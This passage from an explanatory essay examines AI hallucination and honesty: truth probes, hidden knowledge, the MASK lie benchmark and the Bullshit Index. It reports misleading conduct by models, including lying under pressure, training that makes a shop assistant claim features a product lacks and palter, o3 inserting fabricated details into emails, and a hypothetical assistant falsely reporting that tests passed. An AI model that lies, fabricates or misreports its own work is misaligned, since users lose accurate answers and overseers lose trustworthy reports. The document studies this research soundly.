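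As of early October, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The shares below are calculated from the published accuracy and index. The leaderboard's top three for accuracy don't include Gemini 4 Carbon or the Opus 5.5 setting in the table, so only limits on the shares can be calculated for those two.

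| Model | Date (2026) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% | at most 35% |

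The best models of October gave fewer wrong answers than the most accurate model of the spring, so progress helped. But Fable 5.1 answered 13% more of the questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro and still got the same share wrong, because it declined less often. Small differences between dates mean little, since Fable 5.1 at the same setting had an index of 43 in September and 46 in October.

Very small models can have the lowest hallucination rates. In September, Artificial Analysis listed one, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. A model that declines nearly every question gets a low rate but is of little use, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy. By October, Google's new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, though the set of models compared may have changed.

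Other tests also show no simple trend. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models classified 200 bacterial species that the researchers had made up, and could answer that a species was unknown. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 92% of answers treated an invented species as real. The small GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, slightly below the full GPT-5, and another small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, had the highest. Among earlier models, *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* reports fabricated or inaccurate details in 61% of cases for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, against 32% for the older GPT-4o.

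OpenAI's summary explains how a small model can be better at recognizing what it doesn't know. A model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. Learning more therefore creates more borderline questions, and how the model handles them depends on how the developer trained it.

### Search, tools and outside checks

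A common remedy for hallucination is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Studies cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that retrieval reduces hallucination, and a calculator or code can do the same in arithmetic. These remedies support the third step of the competence argument.

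But search often finds nothing useful, and the model must then guess or abstain under the same scoring as before. Some questions also have no findable answer, such as the birthday of a private person who has never published it. If a model has the right document in its input and still invents a detail, a lack of knowledge no longer explains the error.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that only outside verification can end hallucination. On their account, a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) learns which words go together but has no representation of the world. It has to continue the text whatever the question, and where its training data are sparse it produces something that sounds right. They say it has no inner state corresponding to "I don't know", so rewarding abstention would only teach it to use the phrase in contexts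 that resemble earlier examples.

The proposed remedy, the Licensing Oracle, checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, it let no false answers through. The design nearly guarantees this result as long as the database is correct. The tests show that outside checking is enough in small, well-catalogued subjects, but not that it is necessary.

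*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a counterexample to the general claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a table, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. The theorem that errors are unavoidable applies only to models that match the distribution of text in their training data, and post-training can move a model away from that distribution. A model that must always produce text can also avoid making a claim by replying "I don't know".

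The stronger claim, that a model cannot tell when it doesn't know an answer, fits badly with the SimpleQA results. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, it answered 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When the instructions pushed it to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. Even without a database, the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. These results come from two separate runs of one model, and they don't show what inside the model determines which questions it skips.

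The sorting was also unreliable, since more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini chose to give were wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that someone who needs a guarantee, such as a pharmacist checking a dose, should have the system look up the answer and refuse to give one if it finds none.

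## Do models know when they are wrong?

The competence argument assumes that a model states a falsehood because it lacks the fact. If its internal state marks an answer as false and it gives the answer anyway, ignorance can't be the explanation. GPT-5-mini mostly skipped questions it would have got wrong, so something in the model seems to track how likely it is to be right. Researchers look for such signals in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as truth from those numbers. In this research, "the model knows" means only that the information is present and that a simple method can extract it.

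### How to train and test a truth probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect some thousands of statements, about half of them true and half false, and label them.
2. Run each statement through the model and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives a list, *h*, of about 4,000 numbers.
3. Fit a classifier that turns *h* into a probability that the statement is true. The simplest kind is linear, *p* = σ(θ · *h* + *b*), where θ holds one weight for each number, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change.
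4. Test the classifier on statements it has not seen, preferably about a different subject.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of cheaper methods, such as asking the model.

The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the probe rates the statement to be true. Step 4 matters most because a classifier with thousands of weights can learn quirks of its training sentences, and those quirks would also raise its score on similar test sentences.

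Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect such a signal. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to correct the error, so a model that predicts text well needs to represent that the sentence is false. They wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics, making most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a reference table. They trained a probe on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. The best probes averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA-2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. OPT scored 54% when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly.

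The probe did worse on sentences that OPT wrote itself, which are the ones that matter for hallucination. It got at most 64% of 245 such sentences right, or 71% after the researchers adjusted its cut-off using some of them. GPT-4 got 84% by reading the same sentences.

Azaria and Mitchell also pointed out that a model may register a falsehood only after writing it, because it produces one token at a time and can't go back. GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong, but the first four words left few true ways to finish. A probe that flags the completed sentence as false doesn't show that the model was planning to write a falsehood when it began.

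### Finding truth without labels

Labels come from people, who may be wrong or unable to check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the researchers tried to do without them by using a fact about logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", attached "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and recorded the activations for both. They then subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply read off the last word. Finally they searched for a probe that made this quantity small, averaged over all questions:

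[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Here *p*⁺ is the probability that the probe gives the "Yes" copy and *p*⁻ the probability that it gives the "No" copy. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that gives every copy 0.5 satisfies this term, but the second term adds 0.25 to its loss. The loss is 0 if the probe gives one copy 1 and the other 0.

This method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for reading the answer from the models' output probabilities and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, and the researchers counted whichever labelling scored higher.

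The more informative experiment began each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the bad examples had changed the model's answers without degrading the information the probe used.

Burns and colleagues described false output as a misalignment between the training objective and the truth. They argued that larger models alone probably wouldn't fix it, because the problem was not a lack of capability.

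### True, or merely likely?

Language models are trained to predict likely text, so a probe that seems to detect truth might only detect likelihood. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed data to separate the two. For example, LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Across their negated sentences about cities, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text that contained no facts did worse than chance on some of the data where truth and likelihood diverged.

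Marks and Tegmark's truth probes carried over well to new subjects in larger models. Probes trained only on comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same. Marks and Tegmark suggested that small models represent surface features of statements, while larger ones represent something more like truth in general.

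Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use this information. They added the truth direction to a model's activations for a statement, or subtracted it, and measured how far the model's verdict of "true" or "false" moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement as confidently as a true one, or the reverse. In the largest model, the direction from the average activations for false sentences about cities to the average for true ones, with negated sentences included, scored 0.81 for turning false into true and 0.95 for turning true into false. A direction computed the same way from text that was merely likely or unlikely scored 0.68 and 0.27, which is lower but far enough from zero to be a concern. However, the cities direction did poorly as a classifier in that model, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

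Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used the same idea to change what models write. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, the best single probe distinguished true answers from false ones 83% of the time, and they estimated a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes and that of the model's written answers. This gap somewhat overstates what the model knew but didn't write, because judging an answer is easier than composing one. They then shifted the activations of the 48 most informative components in a direction associated with true answers while the model was writing. This raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a measure that counts answers both true and informative. Shifting the activations in a random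 direction barely changed the original LLaMA's score.

Pushing too hard made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. Gains on other tests were small, at 1.5 to 4.7 points, so the direction was partly specific to TruthfulQA. Even so, the push added no new facts about the topics in the questions, so at least some of Alpaca's errors were not caused by lacking the relevant facts.

### Right answers that models don't give

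Chatbots usually give an answer inside a longer reply, and earlier probes had mostly read the end of that reply. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found that the signal of whether an answer is right is strongest at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes reading those words had an AUC of 0.85, meaning an 85% chance of scoring a random right answer above a random wrong one. The AUC was 0.71 for probes reading the last token and 0.75 for the best method using output probabilities. There was also a strong signal just after the question, before the model had written anything, so the model's tendency to stick with a bad opening explains only part of the problem.

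They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This hardly helped on questions the model usually got right. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model mostly gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or switched between the two.

These results show that a model can favour a wrong answer while its activations favour the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure how often. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

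*K* = (1/|Ω|) · Σ 1[*S*(*a*) > *S*(*ã*)]

Ω is the set of all pairs of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *ã*, *S* is a method for scoring answers, and the bracket equals 1 when the right answer scores higher. *K* is the share of pairs that *S* ranks correctly. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a scoring method that uses its activations gives a higher *K* than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

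The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The activation score came from a linear probe trained on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so the probe could not have learned the test facts itself. One question to Gemma 2 was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that has the same code as a BMW engine.

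| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

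On its own, Gemma would usually write "BMW". The probe ranks both right answers first, so it counts as having perfect knowledge. But it gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, just ahead of "BMW Group", so "perfect" here means correctly ordered and doesn't imply much confidence.

Across the three models, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama did well when asked whether a given answer was true. Asking that question revealed most of the knowledge that didn't show up in Llama's own answers.

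For 56% of the questions, a model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list of attempts by hand, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. So for roughly one in six of the questions that the models never got right, the activations contained enough information to recognise the answer. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy reached 32.0% when the right answer was always on the list.

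### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To say "I don't know", a model needs some signal that it doesn't know. Ackermann and Emanuilov denied that language models have one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known ones, about which the model got at least two facts right, and unknown ones, about which it got everything wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

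Increasing the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 test questions, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the model made refusals much rarer. The model refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the researchers increased the "known" feature. Across all the questions, though, this change reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, and the increases were large, about twice the usual size of the activations.

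Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features still controlled refusals in the chat version. So pre-training had produced a signal for unfamiliar names, which post-training seems to have used. But the signal is only about names. A model could recognise a well-known researcher's name without knowing the title of his dissertation, and the "known" feature would then be misleading.

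### What else a probe might be reading

Levinstein and Herrmann raised the best-known objection in 2023. They found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not", as they would if they had learned which words tend to appear together. Marks and Tegmark accepted the criticism and trained on statements together with their negations, which helped. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the problem also shrinks as models improve. Probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B.

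Probes are harder to transfer to a different kind of task. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten tasks and tested it on another, it rarely beat simply using the model's output probabilities, except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of trivia. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the truth directions for different tasks can be at right angles, so a reading along one gives no information about the other.

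*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five types of factual truth but missed sycophantic falsehoods, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type at once worked on all of them, so they share a common direction, though a probe trained on a narrow set may miss it. Transfer between plain facts and sycophancy was also much better in base models than in chat models. Post-training had apparently made the model represent sycophantic falsehoods less like ordinary ones, which is hard to explain as a lack of knowledge.

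A deeper problem is that truth usually coincides with other properties in the training data, such as being widely believed. "Tokyo is in Japan" is both true and commonly believed, and Marks and Tegmark conceded that their simple statements couldn't separate the two. The label-free method has the same trouble, since whether most people would agree with an answer also flips between "Yes" and "No". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised ambiguities of this sort. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledged that its truth probes might be tracking coherence or likelihood. But it found that the direction separating what people of a past era believed from what they thought false was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the two directions are at least not identical.

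*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a version of the problem similar to CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. If researchers train a probe only on cases where the model answers truthfully, the true answer is always the one the model was told to give, so the probe may learn to detect either. When the instructions later call for a false answer, the probe's accuracy can drop below chance. Because the probe was partly tracking the instructed answer, the truth only appears to have vanished from the activations.

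The most serious challenge to claims of hidden knowledge is *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), which compared probes with a simple classifier that used only ten features of the visible answer. In the usual set-up, where a probe judges answers that the model wrote, the classifier did as well as the probes or better. Careless marking of answers as right or wrong also created a false signal. A probe's success on a model's own answers may therefore show only that the text of wrong answers differs from that of right ones.

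They also built a test without this flaw. An ant moves around a grid, and a statement gives its final position, with no clue in the wording to whether the statement is right. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, neither its output nor a probe did much better than chance. On short paths, the output scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The probe still found some knowledge that the output didn't show, but much less than headline figures such as Li's 40-point gap would suggest.

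Orgad's answer-choosing experiment and Gekhman's rankings are less exposed to this criticism than simple true-or-false probes, because they compare answers to the same question. But right and wrong answers to one question can still differ in style or length. Probes also need access to a model's activations, so most of this evidence comes from small open models that are years behind the ones people use.

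### Unknown, unexpressed and wrongly believed

The evidence shows three kinds of hallucination: the model lacks the fact, it has the fact but gives a wrong answer anyway, or what it has learned is wrong.

| Kind of hallucination | Typical case | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | A stranger's birthday | Many different answers on repeated asking; an "unfamiliar" signal if the name is obscure |
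| Known but not expressed | Gemma and the Volvo B58 | The right answer appears under another question, or a probe ranks it first |
| Wrongly believed | A mistake that the training text repeats | The same wrong answer every time, with no internal sign of doubt |

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) examines the difference between errors models make because they don't know a fact and errors they make despite knowing it. It uses four settings that induce the second kind in three models. The comparison covers only cases where a model clearly knew the fact or clearly didn't, and leaves out those in between.

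*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones. Dingeto gave eight open models questions with several candidate answers and used their activations to identify which answer they recognised. This picked out the right answer 70% to 87% of the time on questions the models knew, but only 28% to 40% on questions they didn't, where chance is 25%. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but when training had removed the knowledge, it fell to the level of questions the model had never known. The paper is a preprint by one author at a company, but a test for hidden knowledge should produce this contrast.

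Errors that come from wrong beliefs are the hardest to detect, because the model's activations contain no sign that the answer is wrong. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe could identify questions on which a model would give many different answers, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which it would keep giving the same wrong answer, the AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. These lower scores fit a model that is simply mistaken, though a poor probe would produce the same result.

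Published estimates of how often models have the relevant knowledge when they answer wrongly depend heavily on the questions. On their two-scientists test, Hu and colleagues asked one Claude set-up about the two deciding facts separately. It knew both in 61% of the cases it got wrong, and neither in at most 5.5%. Those questions were designed to mislead and used facts that models tend to know. By contrast, on the obscure questions in *Inside-Out*, the probe could find the right answer for only about one in six of the questions the models never got right. Neither study measured wrong beliefs or used a sample of what people ordinarily ask.

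Under the elicitation test from the Codex paper, a wrong answer is misalignment if the model could have given a better one and could tell that the user wanted it. Someone who asks a factual question plainly wants the true answer, so the remaining question is whether the model could have given it.

Errors where the model knows the right answer but doesn't express it fail the test and count as misalignment. Recognising the right answer when someone offers it is a task that requires the knowledge, and completing such a task is one of the two ways to show that a model is capable under the Codex definition. The cause may be mundane, such as a familiar association with the letters "B58", but the model has still asserted something that its internal state doesn't support, which is a failure of honesty as well as accuracy.

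When a model doesn't know the answer, it could often say so, which the user would prefer to an invention. A guess counts as a capability failure only if nothing inside the model distinguished it from knowledge. If the model's activations mark a name as unfamiliar and it guesses anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded guessing, the guess isn't a capability failure. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it knows the answer. In a study by Kumaran that *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises, models' stated confidence was a better predictor of whether they would go on to answer than of whether the answer was right, though their token probabilities did track correctness.

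A model that believes and repeats a mistake it absorbed in training is like an assistant who sincerely but wrongly thinks his employer likes apples. It is honest and inaccurate, and better data would help it more than better aims. However, a model may know the truth even when attempts to elicit it fail, and some apparent false beliefs turn out not to be beliefs. Alpaca repeated popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA as though it believed them, but its score doubled when Li and colleagues shifted its activations.

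## Lying, indifference to truth, and false reports of work done

Suppose a shopper asks an online assistant whether the cheapest phone on the page supports 5G. It doesn't, but the assistant says yes. If the assistant misread the specification, it is mistaken. If it read the specification correctly, it is lying. It may also have said yes without looking, because shoppers like to hear it. A test of accuracy would mark the answer wrong in all three cases. A test of honesty compares the answer with the information the assistant had, so it would pass the assistant that misread and fail the one that lied. It would also fail the one that never looked, because that assistant had nothing to support its answer. Improving the assistant's reading would correct only the misreading.

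### Frankfurt's bullshitter

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a human counterpart to the assistant that never looked. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it, though what he says may happen to be true. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt argues that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing by passing himself off as someone reporting facts. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lies, because the liar at least treats the truth as something that matters.

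In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, applied this account to ChatGPT. They argued that a language model produces likely text and was not designed to represent the world. The word "hallucination" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They distinguished *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They thought ChatGPT produced at least soft bullshit, and hard bullshit too if we credit it with intentions.

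One objection is that indifference is itself an attitude, and a program may have no attitudes. Hicks and his co-authors replied that indifference is just the absence of concern. Fisher points out that this doesn't solve the problem, since the wind has no concern for truth either, and nobody accuses it of bullshitting when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees. The wind isn't saying anything, and if a chatbot has no intentions, perhaps it isn't either. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* similarly argues that Frankfurt's account presupposes an agent capable of knowing things, so applying it to a language model is a category error.

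Fisher's own solution avoids mental terms. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a factual question without having assessed the answer for truth or falsity. Whether it does so then depends on whether the system contains a checking procedure. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It described a garden party in 1992, the photographers and his good-natured smile. A month later it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. Two replies can't show what had changed, but they illustrate her point that a model need not bullshit.

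Her definition also makes the thesis testable, and some evidence counts against the sweeping version. Shifting activations along a truth direction changes what models answer, and GPT-5-mini mostly skipped questions it would have got wrong. It is debatable whether that counts as "assessing" an answer, but it is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. The thesis also has a weakness as a way to classify failures, because if everything a chatbot writes is bullshit, including its true answers, the word doesn't distinguish a model that invents a garden party from one that declines to.

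### Measuring lies apart from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They complained that developers often present truthfulness scores as honesty scores, so that a model which knows more appears more honest. Their test covers about 1,500 examples and works as follows:

1. Take a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
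2. Give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which a false answer would serve some purpose, such as a stronger grant proposal or press statement.
3. Ask about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two more indirect questions. If the answers agree, treat them as the model's belief.
4. Have another language model record what each reply commits itself to, and compare the results by program.

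A model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. For the poverty example, the possible verdicts are these:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Honest |
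| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie, though the statement is true |
| Inconsistent | Either | No belief | Not counted as a lie |

Of ten prominent models from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. Many of the remaining replies were evasive, and no model was plainly honest more than 46% of the time. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

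More capable models were not more honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative figure probably overstates how much scale reduces honesty. Smaller models gave consistent neutral answers less often, and a model without a consistent belief can't be caught lying. But if dishonesty came from a lack of knowledge, the correlation should have been clearly positive. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning.

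MASK counts some statements as lies even when the model is doing what its user asked. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include invented statistics, drafts that already contain falsehoods and requests for disinformation. A model that writes a false press statement at its user's request deceives the public but obeys the user. Judged by whose wishes the failure goes against, this case is more like misuse than like the assistant that falsely tells a shopper the phone has 5G. Ren and colleagues also assume that the intent to mislead is built into each scenario and don't check for it separately, so a model playing a press officer counts as lying.

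MASK detects only false statements, so a model can pass it while misleading people with true ones. Philosophers call this paltering, and it mattered in an experiment on training.

### Training for satisfied customers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested assistants in a simulated shop much like the one with the phone. The assistant had data about each product, while the shopper could see only the price. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-based stage of the InstructGPT recipe, with the shopper's immediate satisfaction as the goal. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

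| What the assistant's data showed about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before | Claimed the product had it, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training had not simply confused the model about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs by asking multiple-choice questions and reading the probability it gave each answer, and found that the claims had drifted away from the beliefs far more than the beliefs had drifted from the truth. To measure this they defined a "Bullshit Index":

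BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, *y* is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false, and *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the last two, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, *r* is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, because a liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

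An honest mistake scores low on this index, which fits the distinction between honesty and accuracy. However, a model that says yes to everything gets no score, because there are no denials to compare, even though it is about as indifferent to truth as a model can be. The index rose by 0.285 after training.

An example of paltering, from another of their tests, is an assistant that praises an investment fund's past returns and leaves out its high risks. The estimated loss to a shopper from paltering also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, overtaking the loss from unsupported claims, which hardly changed. These estimates are less reliable than the figures in the table. A language model labelled the replies for both, but whether a reply is paltering is more a matter of judgement than whether it claims a feature. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label replies for paltering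 and the other misleading habits, the labellers often disagreed.

InstructGPT seems to contradict these results, since human feedback halved the share of its closed-domain answers that contained invented information. The difference is probably that its raters could check those answers against a source text included in the question, while in the shop a pleasant falsehood about 5G gets a top rating unless the shopper discovers it before rating. The shop experiment shows that training can reduce a model's regard for truth while leaving most of its knowledge intact, which a pure capability account doesn't predict. It used small models and a deliberately narrow reward, so it doesn't show that commercial training makes chatbots this dishonest.

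### Hallucination as a character trait

Other researchers look for such tendencies inside the model as *persona vectors*, which are directions in its activations, similar to truth directions, that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. To find one, researchers give the model opposite descriptions of a character, ask it the same questions under each, and compare the activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used five pairs of descriptions and 20 questions for each trait, plus another 20 questions for evaluation. Its four main traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

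*Steering at the Source* (2026) adds hallucination to the list. It defines a hallucinating model as one that makes things up "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative" when it is unsure. But a model can state a plausible falsehood confidently without that motive, as when a base model writes "15 June" for a stranger's birthday because it has to write some date. Because the definition includes a motive, it would make hallucination an alignment failure before any experiment.

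A direction found this way may represent either bluffing or obedience, because the activations were recorded while the model was following instructions to bluff. We can learn much from it about ordinary hallucination only if it is also active when a model invents a dissertation title without being told to bluff.

### Work that never happened

A false report of work is the hardest failure to name. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a bug and run the tests. The assistant edits the file and replies that all the tests passed, but its command log contains no test run.

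Similar complaints followed OpenAI's release of o3. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi quotes a user, Peter Wildeford, who said o3 tried to sneak fabricated information into his e-mail drafts and called it the first model in which he could "feel the misalignment". Anecdotes like this don't show how often o3 fabricated information, or why.

The missing test run differs from a wrong birthday in one important way. The fact at issue is what the assistant itself has just done, and if its log is in its input, it has only to read it. MASK has a similar category, in which the system's instructions supply the facts and the researchers therefore don't need to ask what the model believes. The six tests classify the false report as follows:

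| Test | Verdict on the false report | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Alignment, if the assistant claims success in order to look finished | Competence, if it lost track of what it had run |
| Elicitation | Alignment: it can write "I have not run the tests", and the user plainly wants to know | Capability, if nothing available to it distinguishes a real run from an imagined one |
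| Goal or capability misgeneralisation | Wrong goal, if training meant to reward finished work taught it to write convincing reports | Goal misspecification, if training rewarded the reports themselves |
| Whose wishes | Against the user's and the developer's | Little |
| Adversary | Not security | Hidden instructions in the code telling it to skip the tests |
| Remedy | Several would do | Which one the developer tries |

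"Hallucination" and "deception" both fit because they describe different parts of the episode. Someone who sees only the reply sees a fluently stated, invented detail, just like a made-up citation. Programmers also often write "I ran it and it works" in the text that models learn from, so a model might produce the sentence because it is common there. Someone who compares the reply with the log sees that the system contradicted its own record in a way that made its performance look better, and calls it deception. But that word implies an intention to be believed, and the log doesn't record intentions.

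Asking the assistant afterwards can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. Ren and colleagues followed each of GPT-4o's replies to the pressure prompts with a question meant to release it from its role, asking whether what it had said was true. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. If an assistant admits when asked that it ran no tests, it is less likely that it simply didn't know when it made the report, though the question may have prompted it to check the log for the first time. If it insists that the tests passed, its answer alone won't show whether it is mistaken or repeating a lie.

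Developers can also train models directly to be honest. Anthropic compared techniques on models that make statements they believe to be false, and found that prompts encouraging honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception worked best. It hoped that a model made reliably honest could help audit the original before release. Ren and colleagues got smaller, partial gains from similar methods on two older Llama models. Instructing the models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%, and adjusting their internal representations raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%.

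A developer could handle the missing test run more simply by having a program compare every report with the log. That would fully protect the programmer from this particular falsehood, but not from false claims about work that leaves no log, such as having read a long contract carefully. An assistant that learned to report success for its own sake would still make those claims.

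## Is a jailbreak a failure of alignment or of security?

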